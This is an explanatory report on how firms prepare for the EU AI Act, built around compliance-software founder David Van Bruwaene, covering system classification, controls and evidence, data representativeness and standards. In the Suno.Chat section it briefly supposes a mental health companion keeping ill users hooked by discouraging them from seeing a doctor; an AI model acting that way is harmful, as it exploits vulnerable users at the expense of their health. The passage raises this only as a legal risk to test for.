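# David Van Bruwaene on preparing for the EU AI Act and automating compliance

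## Who Van Bruwaene is and what the EU AI Act asks of firms

David Van Bruwaene is an entrepreneur and former philosophy lecturer in Kitchener, Ontario. He is co-founder and chief executive of Fairly AI, which sells software for checking AI systems against laws and internal policies. The company renamed itself Asenion when it bought the Swedish firm anch.AI. It markets its software partly as a way to comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its strictest duties do not apply yet. Van Bruwaene advises firms to turn the rules into checks that run on the AI system itself, and to keep running them after launch.

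### From philosophy to compliance software

Van Bruwaene came to AI through logic. In a January 2021 episode of the Data Transformers Podcast, *Good Artificial Intelligence Governance is Good Business*, he said that he kept getting better marks in logic during his undergraduate philosophy degree, came from a family of computer scientists, and worked on projects in LISP, a programming language with a long history in AI. He then went to Cornell for graduate study. The Org's *David Van Bruwaene*, a short career profile, lists a master's degree in philosophy and a doctorate that he "has pursued" at Cornell with a minor in cognitive science, which leaves unclear whether he finished the doctorate. According to a copy of his LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker, he taught at Cornell from 2006 to 2012 and later at the University of Waterloo.

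While teaching at Waterloo, he started consulting for VISR, an online-safety start-up. He built its software for detecting cyberbullying, according to his Dataversity biography, and his profile on The Org mentions algorithms that sorted children's social media sessions for signs of their behaviour and mental health. When VISR stopped selling to consumers, it offered him the job of chief executive because he knew the product well. SafeToNet, another online-safety company, bought VISR in 2018 for an undisclosed price, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, and he became a director of SafeToNet.

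Fairly AI's official history begins in 2015 with a research project across philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, and the company incorporated in April 2020. But on the podcast, Van Bruwaene said he decided to work on responsible AI after the sale of VISR, so 2015 probably marks the start of an interest more than of a product. He told the business site Made in CA that he founded the company because running AI projects had shown him "the bottleneck around compliance" and how automation might clear it.

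Banks were the first market. Fairly AI offered them bias detection, monitoring and automatic documentation for the models they use in decisions such as lending. BetaKit reported funding of US$1.7 million in about April 2023, in a round that Flying Fish Partners led. (BetaKit also listed US$1.1 million from June 2021 and a $600,000 extension from November 2022. Those two add up to exactly the same figure, so the headline number may be a running total.)

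The European side of the business came from Fairly AI's purchase of anch.AI, a Stockholm company led by Anna Felländer that assessed clients' uses of AI for ethical and legal risk. FinSMEs' *anch.AI Raises $2.1M in Seed Funding* reports that anch.AI had more than 20 client organisations and that Benhamou Global Ventures was the lead investor. The main account of the purchase, *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, comes from Benhamou Global Ventures, which had a stake in the company being bought. The announcement is undated, but it says anch.AI's method was nine years in the making and that the work began in 2016, which points to 2025. The new name refers to Isaac Asimov and his laws of robotics.

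Asenion appears to be small and still in business. In December 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) awarded "Fairly AI (o/a Asenion)" $300,000 to commercialise a tool that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. This was the smallest of the twenty awards announced. The government's *Grants and Contributions* register lists the company's legal name as Fairly AI Inc. and the agreement's end date as June 2027. Populer's business directory entry, *Asenion (formerly Fairly AI + anch.AI)*, lists 11 to 50 staff. In May 2026 the Ethical AI Governance Group, an industry body, still described Felländer as co-founder of Asenion when it made her head of its European branch (EAIGG, 2026).

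### What he has said in public

Van Bruwaene has made few detailed statements on the AI Act. His public record consists mostly of short pieces for business readers, several of which promote his product. Besides the podcast, the founder interview and the company announcement, it includes *Bias in AI*, an article for the trade magazine KMWorld; an interview with Douglas Blakey, editor of Retail Banker International; and *Empowering Canadian Innovation*, a post under his byline that Fairly AI supplied to the Canadian Chamber of Commerce. Only the podcast has a firm date. The others have to be dated from the events they mention or from the name the company was using.

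| Source | Kind | Probable date | His words on EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Transformers Podcast | Recorded talk | 5 January 2021 | Expects possible EU legislation |
| KMWorld | Trade article on bias | After April 2021, before the final Act | Cites the Commission's first draft and urges support for regulation |
| Blakey | Banking interview | 2021 to 2023 | None; speaks of regulation in general |
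| Made in CA | Founder interview | 2023 or later, before the change of name | None |
| Van Bruwaene | Chamber of Commerce post | Before the change of name | None |
| Benhamou Global Ventures | Company announcement | Probably 2025 | None in his own quotation |

Van Bruwaene's only direct comment on the text of the EU's rules concerns a draft about three years older than the law firms now have to follow. His advice on policies, checks and monitoring is general, so it has to be compared with the Act to see whether it fits.

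His colleagues' statements are also easily misattributed to him. His co-founder, Fion Lee-Madan, warned in an interview with BetaKit that AI compliance is "a ticking time bomb", and Felländer promised a "reliable fast track solution" for the AI Act. In the Asenion announcement, Van Bruwaene made the broader claim that there was a "fatal misalignment between how engineers optimize AI and what matters to humans".

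### Mixed feelings about regulation

Van Bruwaene told Blakey that he had mixed feelings about the need for regulation. He saw banks hiring people and setting up specialist teams to find bias in their models, which suggests that the industry could do a fair amount unprompted. But he doubted this would last, because of the profit motive. He said that "unless there is a regulatory push there will not be the same priority".

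In the same interview, Van Bruwaene described checks that a bank could already run without a new law. One is to see whether the training data contains enough people of each race, age and gender for the model to be accurate about all of them. Another is to look for inputs that stand in for those traits, as a postcode can for race. He saw the obstacle as low priority more than lack of knowledge, because a bank might never get round to the checks while other projects bring in money. He thought guidance from regulators would help.

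This partly conflicts with his pitch to business. In the Chamber of Commerce post he called responsible innovation "a significant competitive advantage", a way to win customers and bring products to market faster. If that were always true, firms would have a profit motive to govern AI well, and regulators would have little need to push them. Both claims could hold if some mistakes mainly harm people outside the firm. For example, a lender whose model unfairly rejects good borrowers may lose a little business without ever noticing, while the borrowers lose the chance of a house.

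Felländer makes roughly this case in Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, where she calls the ethical risk of AI a "negative externality", the economist's term for harm that falls on outsiders, such as pollution. Van Bruwaene does not state this step, but his remark about the profit motive seems to depend on it.

He also has a commercial interest in regulation. Fairly AI sells to organisations that must show they follow rules, so more rules mean more customers, and Lee-Madan told BetaKit that the arrival of competitors showed "there is money to be made". His argument may still be right, but his support for regulation counts for little as independent evidence that regulation works.

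Van Bruwaene did not express these mixed feelings in the KMWorld article, where he called it important to advocate for regulations. He cited an unnamed survey in which 81% of technology leaders who use AI thought government rules would help to define and prevent bias. He also wrote that the European Commission had produced its draft of 21 April 2021 "by adopting the OECD AI Principles" of 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich democracies, and its principles are recommendations on topics such as transparency, safety and accountability.

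The dates are right, but "adopting" is too strong. The Commission was proposing a law, while the OECD's principles are not binding. FTI Consulting's *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias Risk in Preparation for EU Regulation* (2022) explained to companies that the draft would ban "unacceptable" uses of AI. The themes are similar, and the final Act's definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's. But a firm that took the sentence literally and prepared by signing up to the OECD's principles would have learned little about which of its systems the law covered or what it had to do about each one.

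### What the Act asks, and from when

The Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says the Act mainly addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but also protects democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use to build many different products.

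A firm's duties depend first on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the tool itself and uses it under its own name, it is both. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system it has bought, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

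The Act applies to many firms outside Europe, which is why a company in Kitchener can build a business around it. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act guide* explains that the Act covers providers and deployers anywhere in the world if they intend their system's output to be used in the EU. Van Bruwaene's Chamber of Commerce post praises Gurulink, a Toronto employment agency with an AI career adviser. If Gurulink offered that adviser to job seekers in Ireland, it would have to work out its position under the Act, even if it had no office in Europe. Bird & Bird adds that foreign suppliers must appoint an authorised representative in the Union, though the Act places that duty only on providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Canada has no comparable law. Bill C-27, which BetaKit described as stalled in 2023, lapsed in January 2025.

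The Asenion announcement opens with the threat of fines of 7% of global revenue. That is the maximum for engaging in a banned practice. The maximum is 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems.

The timetable has changed since the company wrote that announcement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay parts of the Act, after what Heesen and Ekstrand (2025), in *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act signal a policy shift*, described as intense pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. The result was the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which appeared in the Official Journal in July 2026 and is now in force, according to the law firm guide Law & More's *EU AI Act*. It moved the high-risk rules to two later dates:

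- 2 December 2027 for systems with a use that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as credit scoring or recruitment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

Law & More calls these dates "settled law, not a planning assumption", so a firm can safely plan around them. The rest of the Act was not delayed. In December 2026, the bans, the rules for general-purpose models, and the transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content apply.

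The delay is awkward for Van Bruwaene's argument. If firms prioritize this work only when regulators push, a bank with a credit-scoring model can now put it off for another sixteen months. In an opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance that lasts*, Ivana Bartoletti (2026) instead treats the extra time as a chance for companies to set up arrangements that will outlast shifting deadlines. That is sensible advice, though it asks firms to do voluntarily what Van Bruwaene suspects they will put off. A company with a customer-service chatbot has less choice, because its transparency duties have already begun.

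## Working out which rules apply to an AI system

In his Chamber of Commerce post, Van Bruwaene lists four things that Fairly AI's product does. The first is to "Simplify Risk Analysis", which he describes as helping businesses "understand and navigate the regulatory landscape specific to their AI applications". This is a sensible first step, because a firm cannot choose its checks until it knows which rules apply to it. But he gives no method for classifying systems in the post. He praises two customers' products, a career adviser and a mental health chatbot, without mentioning how any law would apply to them.

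The AI Act has a method for working out which rules apply to a system, but companies find it hard to use. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025. The companies mostly liked the idea of regulating by risk, but they struggled to tell which systems were high-risk and who was responsible when several firms were involved in one system.

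The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and consulted on them until 23 July. They contain worked examples for the uses that the Act lists. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from a software vendor, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but a firm that departs from it will still want a good written reason.

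### The order of the questions

The Act applies to each AI system separately, so a firm first needs a list of its systems. The list should include AI tools it has bought and AI features inside ordinary software, since deployers have duties too.

For each system, the firm then records its role (provider, deployer or both) and the system's intended purpose. The provider sets the intended purpose, and its advertisements, sales material and technical documents all count as evidence of it. The Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

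The next step is to check whether the Act bans the use outright, since no safeguard makes a banned system lawful. Article 5 bans, among other things, social scoring, manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. The AI Omnibus added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the political deal behind the amendment, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. So the maker of a general image generator has to check this too, even if nobody there intended that use.

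A system that passes this check can still be high-risk in one of two ways, the first of which is through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The AI Omnibus clarified what a safety component is and left AI-enabled machinery mostly to the machinery rules, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

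The other way a system can be high-risk is through its use. Annex III names eight areas, including employment, education, biometrics and law enforcement, but only the specific uses listed under each area count. In the European Commission's examples, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while software that allocates office desks is not.

A system with a listed use can still escape the category if its part in the decision is minor. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does at least one of the following:

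- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's sudden change in grading, and leaves any correction to a person who reviews the case properly.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's documents.

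The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work, health, interests or behaviour. This rules out a lot of hiring and teaching software, which is often built to evaluate people. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must write down their reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Commission points out that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a tool that ranks CVs stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

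The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images and sound so that machines can detect them as AI-generated. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. Most AI systems fall under none of these headings, and the Act imposes almost no duties on the firms that make or use them.

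### PathPilot: career advice or recruitment?

Van Bruwaene does not classify the two products he praises, so the analysis below is this report's own. It is based on his short descriptions and assumes that people in the EU use the products.

Van Bruwaene describes Gurulink's PathPilot as an "AI Career Companion" that offers personalised guidance and customised learning journeys. The Commission gives a similar example, a tool that ranks vacancies for a job seeker and shows the results only to that person. That tool falls outside the high-risk employment category because the job seeker starts and controls it and the employer is not involved. On that reading, PathPilot is not high-risk.

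But Gurulink is an employment agency, and its case is close to another of the Commission's examples, a system that employment agencies use to match candidates with vacancies. That system may also suggest jobs to job seekers, but it is high-risk because the agency's caseworkers rely on its output when they refer people to employers. The software could be nearly identical in both examples, because the classification depends on who sees the results and what they do with them.

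If Gurulink's recruiters could look at a user's PathPilot skills profile while drawing up a shortlist, the product would probably count as high-risk. The exemption would not apply, because the product would be profiling people. Splitting it into two programs would not help, because the Commission would treat an adviser and a ranking tool that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

The learning journeys need to be checked separately against Annex III, which lists systems that decide admission to education or training, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should get, or watch for cheating in tests. Recommending courses to a person who is free to ignore the advice falls outside all of these. So does voluntary practice with feedback, as long as it does not lead to a recognised certificate. However, the Commission does consider a tool high-risk when a regional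 employment agency uses it to match applicants to apprenticeships. If a public body hired Gurulink to allocate training places, and Gurulink used PathPilot to do it, that use alone would make the product high-risk.

As Van Bruwaene describes it, then, PathPilot probably brings only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI.

### Suno.Chat: companion or medical device?

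Suno.Chat, from Suno Wellness, is a mental health companion app. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has no entry for mental health, and the Commission notes that the Act does not specifically list companions that work through language. A chatbot that lets people talk about a bad day is subject to the same transparency duties as any other chatbot.

Product law could change that. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease, but software for general wellbeing is not. An app that offers company on stressful days is probably a wellness product. If Suno Wellness advertised it as reducing the symptoms of depression, that would sound like treatment, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment. The app would then be high-risk, even if its code stayed the same.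 Van Bruwaene's phrase "mental health companion" could describe either a wellness product or a medical device.

Emotion recognition is another thing to check. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. This covers a chatbot that infers sadness from the sound of a user's voice, but not one that infers it from their words. The voice chatbot would normally be high-risk. The Commission also counts a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood as emotion recognition, even if only the wearer sees the results.

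If Suno Wellness added voice calls and used tone of voice to judge mood, the update could therefore move the app into the high-risk category, even if it seemed routine. If an employer then gave that version to its staff, the ban on emotion recognition at work could apply, unless the purpose was medical or safety-related. The distinction between voice and text is fairly clear but odd, since what people type to a companion may reveal more about their state of mind than their voice does.

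The ban on exploiting vulnerability also matters more here than for most chatbots. Article 5 forbids systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Sadness and loneliness are not on that list, but a serious mental illness can count as a disability, and some users will be young or poor. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a companion that kept ill users hooked by discouraging them from seeing a doctor might break it even if nobody at the company wanted that. Nothing in Van Bruwaene's description suggests that Suno.Chat does this, but the company could only rule it out by testing how the app behaves.

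### How firms get it wrong

A system's category depends on how it is used, but it is easy to judge the underlying model instead. PathPilot and Suno.Chat could run on the same language model and fall into different categories. Separate rules cover the model itself and apply mainly to the company that trained it.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT firm that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4, sold them under its own brand, and did not know whether this made it the provider of the model. The firm decided it was not, because it had only changed the prompts and connected the model to customers' documents. It was still the provider of the chatbot system. It did not consider that system high-risk, because it had excluded high-risk uses in its policy and limited them by technical means. Under the later draft guidelines, the technical limits would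 probably count for more than the policy.

Unique AI, a Swiss company in the same article, sells banks and insurers a platform for AI agents. Like the IT firm, it builds on OpenAI's models with prompts and document search, and it excludes high-risk uses. But after taking legal advice, it classed itself differently, in most cases as a distributor, which has much lighter duties than a provider. It is hard to see why the Act's definition of a provider fits one of these firms and not the other, though the way Unique AI delivers its software may justify the difference.

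A correct classification can also go out of date. For example, a company might correctly record its general AI office assistant as low-risk, and a year later someone in personnel might start using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the personnel department has probably made its employer a provider without knowing it.

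A company that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought also becomes the system's provider. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Endal and colleagues find this definition vague. The original provider stops being the provider of that version, but it generally still has to supply information and technical access. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these changes of role.

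### What software can sort out, and what needs a lawyer

Software can help with much of this by keeping the inventory, sending the same questions to whoever is responsible for each system, and alerting people when a supplier, a feature or the stated purpose changes. The office assistant goes wrong mainly because nobody notices that staff are using it for something new. An alert could fix that if someone tells the software about the new use.

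Questionnaires can help with a first sorting of which rules apply. The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025) is a free questionnaire from a non-profit that works on AI risk. It covers the user's role, the high-risk lists, the prohibitions and the transparency duties, and ends with the articles that apply. AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool* is a commercial product that applies fixed rules to the user's answers and keeps a language model's interpretation separate. That seems a good design, because a lawyer can trace a fixed rule back to the text of the Act.

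Fixed rules have to be updated when the law changes, though. The Institute's questionnaire dates from July 2025 and still lists machinery in the part of Annex I that leads to the full high-risk duties, although machinery is no longer in that part. The Institute also suggests that users consult a lawyer if they are unsure whether their product needs an outside assessment.

The bigger difficulty is that whoever fills in the form has to judge whether a system does only preparatory work or materially influences a decision, which depends on how people will use it. Even the Commission's draft has an example that looks doubtful, and a product manager choosing from a drop-down menu is unlikely to do better. In the example, an invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that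 they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this as improving a completed human activity. Yet the system is evaluating a student's behaviour from personal data, which sounds a lot like profiling, and profiling rules out the exemption.

That manager also has a reason to pick the answer that brings fewer obligations. Hacker and colleagues say one way companies are adapting to the Act is by positioning themselves to minimise their exposure to regulation. The authorities can overrule a provider's classification, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, but they may not do so until long after launch.

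Van Bruwaene's promise to simplify risk analysis is realistic for the many systems that are clearly outside the listed uses. A lawyer should review any system with a listed use whose provider claims the exemption, and any product marketed with health claims. Gurulink and Suno Wellness are both borderline cases and need legal advice before selling in Europe.

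## Turning legal requirements into controls and evidence

A firm that provides a high-risk system has to show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Van Bruwaene described his product's approach to this when Made in CA asked for Fairly AI's "magic sauce". He said it manages policies through to "verifiable controls that operate at the system level".

He did not elaborate, but a system-level control is probably a check on one particular model, such as counting how many women over 60 appear in the data behind a lending model. A policy promising fair AI, which many companies have, covers the whole organisation. The control is presumably verifiable if an outsider could confirm the firm's finding from the record.

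Van Bruwaene blurs this distinction in his Chamber of Commerce post, where the item "Implement Custom Controls" offers "tailored policies". A policy only sets out what staff should do. A small company that bought a well-written policy and did nothing else would have no evidence that anyone followed it.

### From the law to a stored record

The full chain has six links. For a lender, it might run like this under Article 14, which requires human oversight:

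1. The legal requirement is that people can oversee the system and override it.
2. The lender's policy is that a loan officer reviews every refusal and may overrule the model.
3. The control is an exercise before launch, in which the lender hides 20 wrongly scored applications among ordinary ones.
4. The pass mark is that the officers catch at least 18.
5. The evidence is a dated record of the cases, the officers' decisions and the version of the model.
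6. The head of lending must retrain the officers or delay the launch if they catch fewer.

The pass mark and the named person are the easiest links to leave out. A control without a pass mark cannot fail, so it is nearly useless. If no specific person has to respond, a dashboard warning can go unanswered for months. The Act supports both links. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance, and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

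Testing the AI system itself is only a small part of the work. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) break the Act's requirements into 66 methods of verification. They call a method a test if it measures how something performs, and use "control" only for processes and documents. Only 13 of the 66 are tests, and five of those concern robustness and safety. Most of the other 53 methods check things like whether the firm has assigned responsibilities or whether a person can take over from the system.

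The team is trying out its list with Scania, a Swedish vehicle maker, on an AI system that detects cyberattacks inside connected vehicles. For this system, the oversight requirement becomes a check that engineers can override its decisions. A person has to do the check, and software can store the result.

The table gives one possible control for each article, again for a lender that builds its own model. The Act does not prescribe any of these controls.

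| Article | Example control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Review foreseeable harms before release and decide which remaining risks are acceptable | Signed risk register |
| 10, data | Compare the margin of error for each group with a pass mark | Test report naming the dataset version |
| 11, technical documentation | Block release while any item in Annex IV is missing | Completed checklist and approved file |
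| 12, logging | Run test applications and look for a log entry for each | Log extract matched to the test cases |
| 13, information for deployers | Have a loan officer use the model from the instructions alone | Notes on mistakes, and the corrected instructions |
| 14, human oversight | Hide wrongly scored applications among ordinary ones | Officers' decisions on those applications |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure accuracy on unseen loans and try to manipulate the model | Accuracy results and attack report |

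The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets smaller organisations supply the technical documentation required by Article 11 on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. Van Bruwaene told Made in CA that smaller organisations were his next market, but the official form could meet some of the needs for which they might otherwise buy software.

### How long to keep documents and logs

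In the KMWorld article, Van Bruwaene recommended thorough documentation so that people from different specialisms can review a model's logic. Article 18 of the Act also requires a provider to keep its documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, these include the technical documentation, the records of the quality management system, any decisions by an outside assessor, and the provider's formal declaration that the system complies.

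Ten years is longer than Fairly AI has existed, so a firm that stores its evidence on any vendor's platform should make sure it can export everything in a form it can still read without the vendor.

Logs have a much shorter minimum. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* explains that providers must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers. For lending, six months looks too short. An applicant refused in January might not complain until September, and by then the lender could have deleted the only record of how the model scored the application. Banks also have to keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. But data protection law limits how long a firm may hold personal data, so the lender needs to write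 down a retention period and the reason for it.

### Does the credit model have enough data?

Article 10 is the requirement that best fits Van Bruwaene's public statements. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.

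Van Bruwaene told Blakey that banks should check that they have enough data on each legally protected group, but he did not say how much is enough. In his KMWorld example of why the amount matters, a dataset contains only two people over six feet tall, both with poor credit, and the model predicts poor credit for everyone that tall.

This can easily happen by chance. If one borrower in five defaults, whatever their height, then two tall borrowers will both default about 4% of the time. A dataset with fifty such pairs would contain about two false patterns of this kind, and a model that fits its data too closely could learn them.

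Now suppose a lender trains a credit-scoring model, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk, on 10,000 past loans. Of these, 300 went to members of one ethnic group. If the default rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error for that group is:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) ≈ 0.045

The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points for the small group and 0.8 points for the other 9,700 borrowers. If the lender observes a 20% default rate in both groups, the true rate could plausibly be from 15.5% to 24.5% for the small group, but only from 19.2% to 20.8% for everyone else.

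The lender's policy might be that the margin for every protected group must be 3 points or less. The number of records this takes is:

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² ≈ 683

The lender has 300, so the control fails, and the person in charge of the data has to act. Collecting more loans in the usual way would be slow, because the lender would need about 22,800 in total to get 683 from a group that makes up 3% of borrowers. The lender could instead add data from another source, since Article 10 allows datasets to meet the standard in combination. It could also delay the launch or narrow the model's intended purpose.

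An easier option is to change the pass mark. At 5 points the lender would need only 246 records, so the same data would pass. At 1 point it would need 6,147. The Act sets no number, so the lender could use any of the three pass marks, but someone has to choose one and be ready to defend it to an authority. Buscemi and colleagues don't help with that choice either, because their check is whether someone has examined the data for gaps in representation.

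The best defence probably starts from the decision the model will influence. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 24%. An error of 4.5 points could push a typical member of the small group over that limit, while an error of 3 points could not. This reason for choosing 3 doesn't depend on how much data the lender has, and the lender should write it down before counting the records.

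A failed check is not necessarily a breach. Article 10 requires providers to identify gaps in their data and work out how to address them, so a lender that recorded a failure and a plan to address it would have useful evidence and be in a better position than one that never checked its data.

### What a pass would leave open

The formula can mislead when a group is small. Both of Van Bruwaene's tall borrowers defaulted, so a program that uses the observed rate of 100% calculates a margin of error of zero, and a group of two people passes. A method designed for small samples gives a range of about 16% to 100%, which better reflects the uncertainty in a group that size. The control therefore needs a minimum group size or a better formula, and someone who understands statistics should check it before the lender relies on it.

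A large enough group can still be unrepresentative. Lenders usually have repayment data only for people they approved, so 683 records could still reflect years of unfair refusals. The records could also all come from one city. Article 10 requires the data to take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires, so a Canadian lender's records might not suit a model that scores applicants in Ireland.

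The count also doesn't show how accurate the model is for each group. To measure that, the lender has to test the model on loans held back from training. If it holds back a fifth of its loans, about 60 will belong to the small group, and the margin of error on that group's default rate will rise to about 10 percentage points.

Van Bruwaene's example of tall borrowers can also illustrate his other check, for inputs that stand in for a protected trait. Men are taller than women on average, so a model that gave tall people lower scores would refuse more men, even if the lender never recorded anyone's sex.

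One way to run this check is to test how well each input predicts group membership and then measure how it affects the results. In KMWorld, Van Bruwaene suggested training several copies of a model on different data to isolate particular variables. The lender could train one copy with postcodes and one without. If removing postcodes halved the gap in refusals between two groups and barely reduced accuracy, keeping them would be hard to justify.

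Many cases are less clear. Income, for example, differs between groups but is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. Van Bruwaene makes a similar point about credit scores, which he thinks reflect past inequality in family wealth. A rule against every input that correlates with group membership would remove most of what a lender uses, so whoever sets the pass mark for this control has to weigh the input's unequal effect against its value, which is harder than choosing a sample size.

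### The data needed to run the checks

The lender can run these checks only if it knows or can estimate which group people belong to. Van Bruwaene's list includes age and gender, which are ordinary personal data, but also race, ethnic origin and religion, which EU data protection law treats as special categories with much tighter limits.

The AI Omnibus put the rules for this in a new Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may use such data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare before their high-risk duties begin.

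The lender has to keep the test report for years, but it might delete the ethnic data used in the test sooner, and then nobody could rerun the test. The report therefore has to record the method and group sizes in enough detail for an outsider to judge the result without the data.

Article 4a also forbids other parties from accessing the data, which matters to companies like Asenion. Under Recital 67, firms may use certified outside services to verify their data, provided the data requirements are still met. But a lender that uploaded its customers' ethnicity to a vendor's platform might break the condition in Article 4a. A lawyer would need to determine whether a vendor acting on the lender's instructions counts as another party. The safer design is to run the check inside the lender's own systems and send the vendor only the result.

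### One control for several frameworks

A lender may also want to follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, or the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The group-size report can count as evidence for Article 10, for the data-quality control in ISO/IEC 42001, and for the part of the NIST framework about evaluating bias. The lender runs the check once and labels the report with all three references, which saves work and is something software does well.

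The same report can pass under one framework and fail under another. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define and meet its own data-quality requirements, so a lender with a 5-point pass mark could satisfy it with 300 records. The NIST framework calls for evaluating bias and documenting the results, so even a report showing a failure would satisfy it. Neither framework determines whether the data is "sufficiently representative" under the Act.

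The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act* (2026) attempts a more careful comparison of the Act with a general catalogue of controls. It grades whether a control equals a provision, overlaps with it, or has no relation to it. This is better than a simple tick, because a reader who sees "overlap" knows that the control may miss part of the provision or go beyond it.

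Even so, a firm could go wrong by following the catalogue alone. Its control on emotion inference prohibits the practice everywhere, while the Act bans it only at work and in education, with exceptions. Its control for identifying high-risk systems does not mention Annex III and covers any system that materially influences a person's decision, which might include a music recommender. The mapping classifies both controls as overlaps. It also rated a control on staff competence as equal to Article 4, on AI literacy, about four months before the AI Omnibus rewrote that article.

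### The one match with legal force

The Act gives legal weight to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. Before the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Once a standard is cited, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but an authority can still prove that they did not.

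CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act. EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the procedures, responsibilities and records that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk systems. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so the presumption of conformity is now available. Guides from the summer may be out of date on this, such as Lumenova AI's *A Summary of EN 18286:2026* (2025), from a vendor of AI governance software, which still describes the standard as uncited.

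According to Lumenova AI, the standard's presumption of conformity covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to write the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. It does not cover the substance of Article 10 or of the oversight and accuracy requirements.

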